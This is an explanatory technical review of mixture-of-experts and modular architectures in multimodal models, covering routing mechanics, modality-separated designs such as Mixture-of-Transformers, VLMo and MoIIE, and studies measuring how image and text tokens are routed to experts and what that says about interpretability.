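# Mixture-of-experts and modular designs for interpretable multimodal models

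## What the modules are and what would make them interpretable

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one type of input, or modality. The inputs are usually images and text, and sometimes audio, video or laboratory values. Some of these models divide part of their computation among separate subnetworks, or modules. The most common modular design is the mixture of experts (MoE), a layer with several parallel subnetworks (the experts) and a small network (the router) that picks a few experts for each piece of input. Other designs reserve a module for one modality, train it for one kind of relation between modalities, or give it a named step in a chain of reasoning.

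Large neural networks are hard to inspect because they spread a single computation over billions of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A model with separate parts looks more promising because, if one part handled pictures and another handled words, an engineer or a doctor might trace a wrong answer to the part that produced it. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialisation among experts as interpretable as well as useful for further training. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists interpretable routing among the field's open challenges. Both can be right because "interpretable" covers several different claims, which can only be told apart by knowing what the modules do.

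### From a picture and a question to one sequence

Most current multimodal models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model represents each token as a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer.

Images also have to be converted into tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, a vision encoder first computes a vector for each small patch of the image. A two-layer network then compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one visual token, which has the same length as the language model's word vectors (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder's patches are 16 pixels square, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches, which merge into 784 tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025). A question such as "How many cups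 are on the table?" adds perhaps ten more.

All of these tokens form a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, works in much the same way, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that it has no separate cross-attention modules to connect image and text. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the vectors at the image's positions in the first three layers of the language model.

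An image position is a place in the sequence occupied by an image token, and a text position is one occupied by a text token. These labels stay fixed, but the two kinds of layer that alternate through a transformer change what the vector at each position contains.

Attention moves information between positions. At the token "cups", an attention layer can gather information from the image positions where cups appear and add it to the vector there. The feed-forward layer that follows works on each position separately, transforming its vector and adding the result back. After a few layers, the vector at the text position "cups" may therefore hold a good deal of visual information. In these language models, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. If the image comes before the question, the question can't influence the vectors at the image positions, so the model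 has to combine picture and question at text positions, where it also produces its answer.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer takes the place of the feed-forward layer and leaves attention as it was. Instead of one feed-forward network that processes every token, the layer has $N$ of them, $E_1$ to $E_N$. Marsili and colleagues set out the usual procedure. Let $h$ be the vector at some position. The router multiplies it by a matrix of trained weights $W_r$, which gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

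$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r h)$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest values, a set $T$, rescales their values so that these again sum to one, and adds up the outputs with those weights:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{i \in T} \alpha_i \, E_i(h), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

For example, suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 have the two largest values, which sum to 0.88. Dividing by that sum gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\,E_1(h) + 0.27\,E_2(h)$. Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token.

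Some models skip the rescaling and use the raw values, here 0.64 and 0.24, according to *Mixture-of-Experts*, an explanatory post from the Vector Institute (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026). In these models, a token whose scores are nearly equal across many experts gets a small output, because most of the total score went to experts that did not run.

The router makes this choice for every token at every MoE layer, and the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of three open vision-language models.

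| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 dense network |

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and each token passes through 384 of them. For the 784 tokens of the example image, the router makes about 300,000 selections.

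### Why models came to have experts

The first mixtures of experts were designed to divide a problem into parts. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a way to train many separate networks so that each learns to handle a subset of the training cases. In a vowel discrimination experiment, the procedure divided the task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve.

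A related experiment shows how easy such a division can be to interpret. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan placed one of nine objects at one of nine locations on a simulated retina and had the system identify either the object or its location. The system had three expert networks of different complexity. The "where" task is simple enough for a network with no hidden units, and in their simulations the simplest expert always learned it, while one of the larger experts learned "what". These roles were easy to name, but Jacobs and Jordan had defined the two tasks in advance, and their gating network, the forerunner of the router, received only a signal indicating which task was due. A present-day router receives the token's current vector and no task label, so researchers have no ready-made list of jobs to match to the experts.

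Researchers developed the modern version for efficiency. A model's capacity to absorb information grows with its number of parameters, but in an ordinary network every extra parameter also adds computation for every input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this by running only a handful of experts for each input, out of as many as thousands. In one series of language models, they raised the number of experts while holding the computation per word roughly constant. With 4,096 experts, four of them active for any input, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than with four experts that always ran. They also noted that experts tended to specialise by syntax and meaning, but this was a by-product. Marsili and colleagues state that designers introduced sparsity for efficiency, not organisation.

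Zheng and colleagues credit the Switch Transformer with bringing sparse experts into large transformers. By 2025 and 2026, the design had become common in open vision-language models. InternVL3.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6V all keep a separate vision encoder and place the experts in the language model that follows it, where image and text tokens pass through the same layers. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Engineers built these experts for a purpose other than interpretability, and the experts were useful without being understandable. The argument that they could make models interpretable came later.

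Shazeer and colleagues observed that an unconstrained router tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and so receive still more tokens, while the others go unused. Developers counter this with load balancing, which spreads tokens more evenly over the experts during training. It can penalise uneven use or make a small correction to each expert's score. ElKady and colleagues explain that load balancing sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match, and that too much of it reduces the specialisation that made experts attractive. A token may therefore have reached an expert because the expert suited it or because training pushed traffic away from a busier one, and the route alone doesn't show which.

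### Three ways to divide the work

Separation by modality assigns modules according to the type of input. A designer can impose this rule by sending image tokens to one set of feed-forward networks and text tokens to another after a shared attention layer. Alternatively, the designer can leave the router unconstrained and check afterwards whether such a division has appeared. The three models in the table above use the second approach. ElKady and colleagues stress that experts in such models develop their roles from the training objective, the data and the routing policy, rather than being predefined modules.

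Separation by interaction role divides the work according to how the modalities relate to each other. The survey by Zheng and colleagues distinguishes evidence that is unique to one modality, redundant across modalities, or synergistic, meaning that it is present only in their combination. For example, when a colleague says "Great work", the unique evidence is that the topic is your work, which only the words tell you. If the colleague also gives a thumbs-up, the evidence of approval is redundant because the voice and gesture both express it. If the colleague rolls their eyes instead, the evidence of sarcasm is synergistic because neither the words nor the eyes would be enough alone. A model built on this scheme has an expert for each role. The synergy expert must take in more than one modality, unlike an image expert or a text expert.

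A model can be divided into modules by reasoning step. If the question is how many cups are in a picture, one module might find the cups, another might count them and a third might phrase the answer. The result passed from one module to the next can be readable, such as a list of boxes drawn on the image, whereas an expert in an MoE layer outputs a long vector that no one can read directly.

These divisions describe different aspects of a model, and a system can have one without the others. For example, an expert that receives only image tokens may help find objects, read signs and judge colours, so we can know its modality without knowing which step of the reasoning it performs.

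### Four claims under one word

Researchers who call a modular model interpretable may mean that an observer can see which module ran, that the module has a describable job, that the model's behaviour depends on the module, or that an explanation in terms of modules is faithful. Each claim needs different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the next.

A routing record, the log of the experts that the router chose for each token at each layer, is enough to show which module ran. The model generates this record whenever it runs, so identifying the module takes almost no extra work in any model with a sparse router. With 300,000 entries for a single image, an analyst has to summarise the record and allow for image tokens usually far outnumbering text tokens. Counting which experts ran also leaves out their weights. In the worked example, experts 1 and 2 both ran, but one had nearly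 three times the weight of the other. Marsili and colleagues therefore define two separate quantities, whether the router selected an expert and how much weight the router gave it.

Showing that an expert has a describable job requires a description that predicts which new inputs the router will send to it, not just a log of past routing. The description should also predict better than more mundane descriptions of the same pattern. Suppose an expert receives most of the tokens from a set of chest X-rays. Both "medical images" and "grey images" fit. Sending the model grey photographs of streets and colour photographs of skin conditions would help to decide between them. Marsili and colleagues produce descriptions without any examples. They translate an expert's router weights into the vocabulary items that these weights most resemble, and a language model judges whether the items belong to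 medicine, mathematics or remote sensing. They then check the labels against the routing of real datasets. This check is the important step, because the labelling model sometimes filed fragments such as "ly" and "ness" under medicine. Some experts may also have no good description, since ElKady and colleagues warn that experts can receive even shares of the input and still learn overlapping or very broad functions.

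Testing whether behaviour depends on a module requires an intervention. A lesion removes a set of experts from a trained model to find out what the model can no longer do. Ge and colleagues take the term from neuroscience, where damage to a brain region can reveal whether a task needs it. There are two ways to remove an expert. In the four-expert example, one can bar expert 1 from selection, which raises expert 2's weight to 0.73 and brings in expert 3 with a weight of 0.27. Or one can leave the routing unchanged and delete expert 1's contribution, so that only $0.27\,E_2(h)$ remains. Either way, the lesioned model needs to be compared with the intact model and with a model missing a random set of experts of the same size, because removing enough of any network will eventually do harm. The test also needs a range of tasks, because a lesion that doesn't affect yes-or-no questions about objects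 might still ruin the reading of street signs.

An expert can process a token without the model depending on that expert. In Qwen3-VL, Ge and colleagues found a group of experts that receive a quarter of all image-token routing and almost no text tokens. Removing all of them lowered average accuracy across the perception and text-reading tests by less than one percentage point. The routing record was accurate, but other experts could do the same job, a property biologists call degeneracy. Conversely, Kimi-VL might depend heavily on its two shared experts, but the routing record gives no information about them because they run for every token.

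Faithfulness, the most demanding of the four, is the extent to which an explanation matches what actually determined the model's output. Suppose a model answers "two" to the question about the cups, with the explanation that the first module found two cups and the second counted them. This may convince a person looking at the picture, but it is unfaithful if the model would have answered "two" whatever the first module had found, perhaps because "two" is the most common answer to such questions in the training data. Researchers can test the explanation by changing parts of the model. If it is faithful, replacing the first module's output with three cups should change the answer to "three", and disturbing a part that the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave it unchanged. Lesion studies normally report an average over many questions, which can't show whether the explanation of a single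 answer is faithful, since a module that matters little overall may have decided that one case. A reader's approval can't show this either, because the explanation would have the same wording whether or not it was faithful.

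## What the architecture alone guarantees

A designer can settle some questions about a modular model before training it. For example, if the code never sends image tokens to a certain expert, no image token will reach that expert on any input. Two guarantees of this kind bear on interpretability. The first specifies which parameters can process the vector at an image position. The second specifies which parameters an engineer could delete without changing the model's output on any text-only input.

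How much a design guarantees depends on how strictly it ties experts to modalities. Zheng and colleagues arrange existing designs along a continuum, from those in which a token's modality determines which parameters process it to those in which the router takes no account of modality.

### One set of parameters for each modality

The strictest design has no router. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) labels every token as text, image or speech and gives each modality its own copy of every parameter except the embeddings.

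To follow the rule, one needs a little more detail about attention. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the layer adds at the first. A Mixture-of-Transformers layer then works in three steps:

1. It multiplies each vector $x_i$ by the query, key and value matrices of that token's modality, $m_i$.
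2. It runs a single attention operation over the whole sequence, text and image positions together.
3. It passes the result at each position through the output matrix, normalisation and feed-forward network of that position's modality.

If $s_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, the attention output is

$$a_i = \Big(\sum_j s_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{m_j}\Big) W_O^{m_i}$$

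The value matrix $W_V$ belongs to the modality of the position that supplies the information, and the output matrix $W_O$ to the modality of the position that receives it.

A text-only input has no image positions, so it never uses the image matrices. In a model for text and images, an engineer could delete half of the non-embedding parameters without changing the output on any text-only input. With speech as a third modality, the engineer could delete two thirds. This doesn't hold for mixed inputs, because the attention sum at text positions includes values that the image matrices produced, so deleting those matrices changes the vectors there too. The guarantee also covers only the finished model. During training, the text parameters adapted to sequences that contained images, and deleting the image parameters afterwards does not undo that.

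An earlier design separates less. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VLMo*, keep one attention layer for all tokens and separate only the feed-forward networks. Each modality has its own expert, and a third expert handles image-text pairs. The type of input and the depth of the layer determine which expert runs:

- An image on its own goes through the vision expert at every layer.
- A text on its own goes through the language expert at every layer.
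- In an image-text pair, each token goes through its own modality's expert in the lower layers. In the top layers, all tokens go through the vision-language expert. These are the last two of 12 layers in the smaller model and the last three of 24 in the larger one.

The vision expert and the vision-language expert can therefore be removed without affecting how VLMo processes text-only input, but the shared attention has to stay. Bao and colleagues started with attention weights from a model trained only on images, froze them while training the language expert on text, and finally trained the whole model on image-text pairs. So even for text alone, VLMo uses attention weights first learned from images.

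VLMo can also run as two separate encoders, one for the image and one for the text, and compare the two resulting vectors with a dot product. Bao and colleagues use this mode for fast image search. Attention never crosses from one input to the other, so the image's vector cannot depend on the text. This isolates the modalities more completely than any other arrangement in this section. However, Bao and colleagues note that such shallow interaction between image and text is not enough for complex tasks such as visual reasoning. Below the top layers, both modes use the same experts and differ only in the span of attention.

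When tokens are assigned to parameters by a fixed rule based on modality, the routing log can be predicted from the input, so it adds no information about the model. For example, anyone who knows that position 40 holds an image token already knows which parameters will process it.

### Separate pools with a shared pool

*MoIIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that strictly separating vision and language experts may hinder links between a word and the part of the picture it names. Its design has vision experts, language experts and shared experts, with one router for image tokens and another for text tokens. The image router picks the $K$ highest-scoring experts from the vision and shared groups and combines their outputs as in an ordinary MoE layer. The text router does the same with the language and shared experts.

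The version that Wang and colleagues tested has four experts per layer: one for vision, one for language and two shared. Image tokens can never reach the language expert. Text-only inputs can never reach the vision expert or the image router, so the vision expert can be removed without affecting them. The architecture does not restrict the shared experts to one modality. If each router picks two of the three experts open to it, at least one must be shared, so no token is processed only by its own modality's expert.

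Sharing experts between modalities guarantees only that text and image tokens can use the same weights. Wang and colleagues call the shared experts "inter-modality" experts and expect them to capture relations such as the one between the word "dog" and the region of the image that shows a dog. But a feed-forward expert processes one position at a time, so it can relate the word to the region only if attention has already combined information from both into a single vector.

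*Hyperbolic and Evidence-Prioritized Experts for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three groups of experts but changes how they work. Its model, AsyMoE, represents the shared experts' features in hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchies, on the grounds that a question usually describes one part of a larger scene. If text tokens cannot reach the visual experts, those experts are as removable as MoIIE's vision expert.

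The language experts in AsyMoE are less self-contained than in any of the designs above. Each has two branches. The memory branch is an ordinary feed-forward network that processes the vector $h$ at its own position. The evidence branch runs its own attention over the input context before it processes $h$. A gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, computed from $h$, mixes them:

$$E(h) = \alpha\, F_{\mathrm{mem}}(h) + (1-\alpha)\, F_{\mathrm{evd}}(h, c)$$

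Zhou and colleagues count image patches as input evidence, so here a "language expert" may draw on the image directly. The gate's value is easy to misread as a measure of how far the model relied on stored knowledge instead of the input. The memory branch also receives $h$, which may already contain visual information from the main attention layers, so a gate of 0.9 doesn't show that the expert ignored the image.

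### Experts that switch off with a sensor

A robot may have a depth camera on one day and a broken one on the next. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE-VLA*, designed a robot controller that takes camera images, an instruction and, where available, readings from an extra sensor. Its experts sit in the part of the model that generates movements, and they process vectors that represent planned actions. Each block with experts does the following:

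1. It averages the encoded tokens of the instruction into one vector, which stands for the task.
2. It scores the action vectors against this task vector and keeps a fixed share of them. The rest skip the block.
3. Each kept vector gathers information by attention from the encoded inputs, which include depth only if the sensor is working.
4. The router scores every expert, general or depth-specialised, for each kept vector.
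5. If the sensor is absent, the block replaces the scores of the depth experts with minus infinity.
6. The expert with the highest score runs, and the block multiplies its output by its softmax probability.

Softmax gives a score of minus infinity a weight of exactly zero, so the depth experts cannot run without a depth sensor, and deleting them would then change nothing. In the version for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, these are 4 of the 12 experts in each such block.

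When the sensor is working, the mask has no effect, so any kept action vector can go to any of the 12 experts. A general expert may receive a vector that already contains depth information from step 3. So if a depth expert ran, the sensor must have been working, but depth may still have influenced the movement even if only general experts ran.

CoRE-VLA works almost as well without depth input, but its architecture may not be the only reason. On LIBERO's long tasks, it succeeded in 97.6% of attempts with depth and 97.0% without. An ordinary dense model trained with depth fell from 94.6% to 72.0% when Zhang and colleagues removed the depth input. But when they trained the dense model with modality dropout, which hides the depth input at random during training, it succeeded 94.8% of the time with or without depth. Modality dropout alone was thus enough to protect a model without experts against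 a missing sensor. Zhang and colleagues attribute CoRE-VLA's higher success rate, a separate benefit, to its learned routing.

### A common pool

Qwen3-VL and the other two models whose dimensions are given in the previous section use a common pool, in which the router may send any token to any expert. ERNIE 5.0, which Zheng and colleagues describe as having modality-agnostic routing, extends this to text, images, video and audio. A common pool guarantees nothing about which modalities an expert will process. An expert that received no text tokens in a million test documents might receive one in the next, because only the learned router weights prevented it. SMAR and SMoES use training to encourage experts to divide by modality, but they don't enforce the division.

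| Design | What selects the expert | Experts open to an image token | Experts certain to be idle without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Transformers | the token's modality | the image set | the whole image set, including its attention matrices |
| VLMo | type of input and depth of layer | vision; vision-language in the top layers | vision and vision-language experts |
| MoIIE | one learned router per modality | vision and shared | vision experts |
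| CoRE-VLA | a learned router with a mask for absent sensors | none, since the experts process action vectors | depth experts, when depth is absent |
| Common pool | one learned router | all | none |

Even a common-pool model usually has a separate vision encoder that text-only input never passes through. A dense model can have one too, so this separation is not a benefit of having experts.

### How a text expert comes to process an image

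These guarantees apply to positions or inputs. They don't cover what information a vector holds when it reaches an expert, and attention keeps changing that information.

The photograph of the table again serves as the example, with 784 image tokens followed by the question "How many cups are on the table?" The model in this example has separate feed-forward experts for image and text tokens, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. MoIIE also puts the image before the text.

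At the start, the vector at each image position depends only on the picture. This remains true after every layer, because attention can add information only from earlier positions, which are all image positions too, and the feed-forward experts add nothing from other positions. The vectors at the 784 image positions are therefore identical whether the question asks about the cups or about the colour of the wall. The image experts receive no information about the question, so they have to produce a description of the picture that would serve for any question.

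The search has to happen at the text positions. At the token "cups", the layer forms a query from the word and matches it against the keys of the image positions. If 70% of the attention weight falls on image positions and 30% on earlier words, most of what the layer adds to the vector at "cups" comes from the picture. That vector then goes to a text expert, because the position still counts as text. The expert receives the word and the visual information as a single vector.

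The model computes the first word of its answer at the last position of the question, which is a text position. If the answer depends on what the picture shows, visual information must have reached that position through attention. Each layer runs its attention before its feed-forward expert, so a text expert receives this information even if it arrives in the last layer. This holds for any model with this architecture that answers questions about images better than would be possible without seeing them. The architecture does not guarantee that the text expert does anything useful with the visual information, which could bypass the expert along the residual connection, the path that carries each incoming vector forward unchanged.

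In a model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, an image expert may process information from the question if the question comes before the image. VLMo does not have this restriction. When it encodes an image and a text together, image and text positions attend to each other, so its vision expert receives vectors mixed with text information from the first layer on.

The argument also depends on the router scoring each token independently of the tokens after it. Some models use expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from a whole batch or sequence. A later word can then displace an image token and change the computation at that token's position. Liang and colleagues omitted the captioning results of a four-expert comparison model because training it with expert choice might have leaked information.

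Text vectors can carry visual content even when they form a separate cluster from image vectors. Liang and colleagues examined a dense model that processes text, image and speech tokens with the same weights. When they plotted the vectors along the directions of greatest variation, the three modalities formed distinct clusters at layers 1, 5, 17 and 32. But such a plot shows only a few of the thousands of directions in which vectors can differ. A vector can sit among the text vectors and still encode, along another direction, that an image shows three cups. Zhang and colleagues assume such mixing in CoRE-VLA. They average only the instruction's tokens to represent the task, and they state that these tokens have already interacted with the visual tokens and so reflect the current scene.

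"Image expert" and "text expert" therefore refer to the positions where a module works. If an engineer deletes the text experts and the model can no longer count cups, the deletion may have damaged its use of the picture, its reading of the question or its phrasing of the answer. Scoped lesions, which remove experts only at image positions or only at text positions, narrow down the cause somewhat.

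### What the designers wanted

Few of these designs were meant to make models easier to understand. Liang and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, and their text-and-image model with 7 billion active parameters matched a dense model of the same size using 55.8% of the training computation. They also tested which parameters to separate by modality. Separate feed-forward networks brought the largest savings, separate attention matrices added further savings, and separate normalisation made almost no difference. When text and images shared one set of parameters and only speech had its own, the gains for text and images disappeared.

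Bao and colleagues wanted accuracy on image-text tasks and fast retrieval. Zhang and colleagues wanted robots that can cope with missing sensors and many different tasks. Zhou and colleagues wanted higher accuracy with fewer active parameters, and answers that stay closer to the input, a goal related to interpretability.

Wang and colleagues compared degrees of separation directly. With 2 million training examples and a small language model, the average score over 13 benchmarks was 57.2 for a common pool of experts, 57.4 for strictly separate experts and 57.9 for MoIIE, which mixes separate and shared experts. These results need not match those of Liang and colleagues, because the two studies used different setups. Liang and colleagues trained models from scratch to generate images as well as text, while Wang and colleagues converted an existing language model and tested it on questions.

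Wang and colleagues also read the scores as a sign of what the shared experts do. They write that MoIIE is particularly effective on knowledge questions and hallucination tests, where a model has to connect concepts with regions of an image. The evidence for this is weak. With 2.7 million training examples, the strictly separate design beat MoIIE by 32.9 to 30.7 on HallusionBench, one of the two hallucination tests. Even a consistent lead for MoIIE would show only that the whole model performs better, not which experts connect words with regions.

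### Experts for concepts

The few researchers who hope to make models easier to inspect tend to tie experts to concepts instead of modalities. In *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, Choi and Kwak (2026) build on earlier work with language models, citing Park and colleagues, who divided a language model's feed-forward layers into about 262,000 experts, each meant to respond to a single feature. Choi and Kwak want such experts to span modalities, so their framework, S3, is meant to activate the same expert or group of experts for a picture of a drum and for the sound of one. Some concepts can't be shared this way. For example, a recording can't convey that a dog is black.

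S3 has three stages. In the first, each modality has an encoder with MoE layers, and training pulls together the vectors of inputs that belong together, such as the image and sound of one clip, and pushes apart those of unrelated inputs. An additional loss spreads the work across the experts. In the second stage, Choi and Kwak freeze the experts and the attention layers and train only the router on a labelled task. In the third, which needs no training, they rank all the router's choices in a batch by score and delete the lowest.

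They claim that this structure makes the experts interpretable units of meaning and gives an engineer fine control over what information the model keeps or discards. The second stage does guarantee that if two tasks start from the same pretrained encoders, their experts are identical, so any difference in how the encoders treat an input must come from the routers. Someone who wants to know why the tasks treat the same clip differently therefore has far fewer parameters to compare.

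The architecture alone does not guarantee a link between an expert and a concept. Choi and Kwak assume this link in their mathematical description, where every concept has its own part of the vector space, but no term in the training objective identifies a concept or assigns it to an expert. They say that when each layer has only a few large experts, several concepts become entangled in each one.

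The architecture also gives only limited control over information. Deleting a route removes one expert's direct contribution to one token, but Choi and Kwak point out that the overall flow of information continues because the residual connection stays in place. Deleting every route to a supposed "voice" expert therefore does not guarantee that the model has discarded information about the voice.

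The main experiments measure accuracy on four benchmarks of sentiment, humour and sarcasm. On MOSEI, the largest, the version with the smallest experts scored 75.8% after the first stage, 77.4% after the second and 78.0% after half of its routes were pruned. Choi and Kwak take the last gain as a sign that pruning removes irrelevant concepts and keeps relevant ones. But the same version still scored 77.0% with nine tenths of its routes pruned, and the two versions with larger experts reached their highest scores, 77.2% and 77.3%, at that level. If a model loses so little, or even improves, when most of its expert computation is removed, then much of what it needs for the task may lie in the attention layers and residual connections, which have no labelled experts.

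## Which experts image and text tokens are sent to

When image and text tokens share a pool of experts, the model's code does not determine which experts process images, so researchers have to run the model on both and compare where the tokens are routed. Most models examined this way show a clear division by modality. The measured size of the division depends a good deal on the text sampled and the formula used to calculate it.

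### A division that no one designed

Marsili and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They sampled 3,840 image tokens and the same number of text tokens. The images came from seven datasets, including microscope slides of breast tissue, flowers and mathematical figures. The text came from seven text-only question sets on subjects such as medicine, arithmetic and law. For each expert they calculated a text share, the fraction of its selections that came from text tokens. Because the samples are the same size, an expert selected at the same rate for image and text tokens should have a text share near 50%.

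In Qwen3-VL the distribution has two peaks instead. Of the 6,144 experts, 462 have a text share between 0 and 5%, and 433 have one between 60 and 65%. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest single-peaked one, rejects a single peak (p < 0.001). The preference for images is stronger than the preference for text, because more than a third of the selections at the text peak are still of image tokens. Gemma-4 also has two peaks. Kimi-VL's distribution is closer to a single peak, which Marsili and colleagues attribute to its smaller pool of 64 experts per layer. Most experts stayed on the same side of 50% when the researchers repeated the count with images at their original widths, at the average width and at the largest width.

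### Counting with unequal numbers of tokens

Ordinary prompts contain unequal numbers of image and text tokens, which skews an expert's raw text share, the fraction of its selections that come from text tokens. Ge and colleagues took 600 questions about images from five benchmarks and counted the text tokens in those same prompts, where Qwen3-VL receives 18 image tokens for every text token. Suppose a layer makes 1,800 selections for image tokens and 100 for text tokens, and one expert receives 2% of each. It gets 36 selections from images and 2 from text, so its raw text share is 2/38, or about 5%, and it looks like an image expert although both modalities use it equally. On these prompts, 60% of all Qwen3-VL's experts have a raw text share below 5%.

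Ge and colleagues therefore compare rates instead of counts. If $P(e \mid \text{text})$ is the fraction of a layer's text selections that go to expert $e$, and $P(e \mid \text{image})$ the same for images, the balanced text share is

$$b(e) = \frac{P(e \mid \text{text})}{P(e \mid \text{text}) + P(e \mid \text{image})}$$

For the expert in the example, this is 0.02/0.04, or 50%. Ge and colleagues present the raw share as the measure Marsili and colleagues use, but the objection does not affect the published result, because the raw and balanced shares are equal when the samples are equal. It does apply to anyone who uses the raw share on everyday prompts.

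The balanced share gives these counts:

| Model | Routed experts | Text share at most 5% | Text share at least 95% | Vision-exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 (16.0%) | 89 (1.4%) | 727 (11.8%) |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 (12.5%) | 9 (0.5%) | 144 (8.7%) |
| Gemma-4 | 3,840 | 292 (7.6%) | 521 (13.6%) | 123 (3.2%) |

The last column uses a second definition, under which an expert is vision-exclusive if image tokens select it more than ten times as often as text tokens do and it gets more than the uniform share of image selections, which is 1/128 in a layer of 128 experts. A text share of 5% means a ratio of 19 to 1, so every expert in the third column meets the first condition. At least 256 of Qwen3-VL's 983 must therefore fail the second. Image tokens select these experts far more often than text tokens do, but still rarely. A map that colours each expert by its text share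 doesn't distinguish them from heavily used ones.

The 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL receive 24.8% of all selections for image tokens, 2.1 times the share they would get if selections were spread evenly across experts, and 0.6% of the selections for text tokens in the same prompts.

Gemma-4 shows the opposite pattern, with more experts reserved for text than for images. Its router also concentrates image tokens on far fewer experts. In each layer, the 16 experts that images use most receive 73% of image selections, compared with 34% in Qwen3-VL. All three models route image and text tokens differently in every layer, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.2 and 0.5 bits, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

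### Why the same model gives different counts

For Qwen3-VL, Marsili and colleagues count 462 experts with a text share of up to 5%, and Ge and colleagues count 983. Their formulas agree whenever the samples are equal, so the difference must come from the inputs, most likely the text. Ge and colleagues' short questions about pictures use a narrow range of language, so an expert that handles legal or medical vocabulary would receive almost no text from them. Marsili and colleagues drew their text from law, medicine and arithmetic, which would give such an expert some text and raise its text share above 5%.

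Another measurement by Ge and colleagues supports this. The vision-exclusive experts receive 0.6% of the text selections in picture questions, but 1 to 4% in ordinary text without images. The label "exclusive" is therefore based on how experts are used on one collection of prompts, and a broader collection would shorten the list of exclusive experts.

In that measurement, text tokens from questions about pictures go to the image experts less often than plain text tokens do. The opposite would be expected if the visual information that attention carries to text positions drew text tokens to those experts. The result fits a router that responds mainly to whether a position holds image or text, but it is only suggestive because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

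Marsili and colleagues describe Kimi-VL as a model of mostly neutral experts, whereas Ge and colleagues find the same shape as in Qwen3-VL, with similar shares of experts in the tail (12.5% for Kimi-VL and 16.0% for Qwen3-VL). The two accounts differ partly because they measure different things. A dip test checks for a second peak, and a distribution with one peak in the middle can still have an eighth of its experts in the tail. But if Kimi-VL's tail is nearly as heavy as Qwen3-VL's, the size of the expert pool explains less than Marsili and colleagues suggest.

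### A model trained on both modalities from the start

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained their own model from scratch on text, video, image-text pairs and a little data on actions. It has 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, of which 16 run for each token. Apart from shared experts reserved for a modality, the router could choose freely. After a trillion tokens of training, they ran web text and captioned images through the model and gave each expert a specialisation score,

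$$S(e) = \frac{P(e \mid \text{text}) - P(e \mid \text{image})}{P(e \mid \text{text}) + P(e \mid \text{image})}$$

where $P$ has the same meaning as before. The score runs from −1 for an expert that only images use to +1 for one that only text uses. It is the balanced text share on a different scale, $S = 2b - 1$, so the thresholds in the two papers can be compared directly. Tong and colleagues call an expert a vision expert below −0.5, which means a balanced text share under 25% and a ratio of more than three to one. The ratio of ten to one that Ge and colleagues require corresponds to a share of about 9%. An expert with a share of 20% is thus a vision expert in the first scheme and not vision-exclusive in the second.

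Even with this looser threshold, the model has many more text experts than vision experts. Gemma-4 also has more text experts, while Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL have more vision experts, so there seems to be no general rule about which modality has more experts of its own. Tong and colleagues suggest that the router in their model may have given text more experts because, in their scaling experiments, language gained more from extra parameters and vision gained more from extra data.

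Text experts dominate the early layers, while later layers contain more vision experts and more experts that process both kinds of token. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes text and images separately first and fuses them later. The counts are weak evidence for this, since an expert can process both text and image tokens, as MoIIE's shared experts do, without relating them to each other.

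This model can generate images from captions and write captions for images. To test whether its experts specialise by task, Tong and colleagues compared how often each expert was active in the two tasks. The rates correlated at 0.90 or more in every layer, and Tong and colleagues conclude that the same vision experts serve both tasks. However, a high correlation is partly to be expected, because they calculated it over all the experts in a layer, including text experts that image tokens rarely select in either task. The near-zero rates of these text experts raise the correlation even if the vision experts differ somewhat between tasks.

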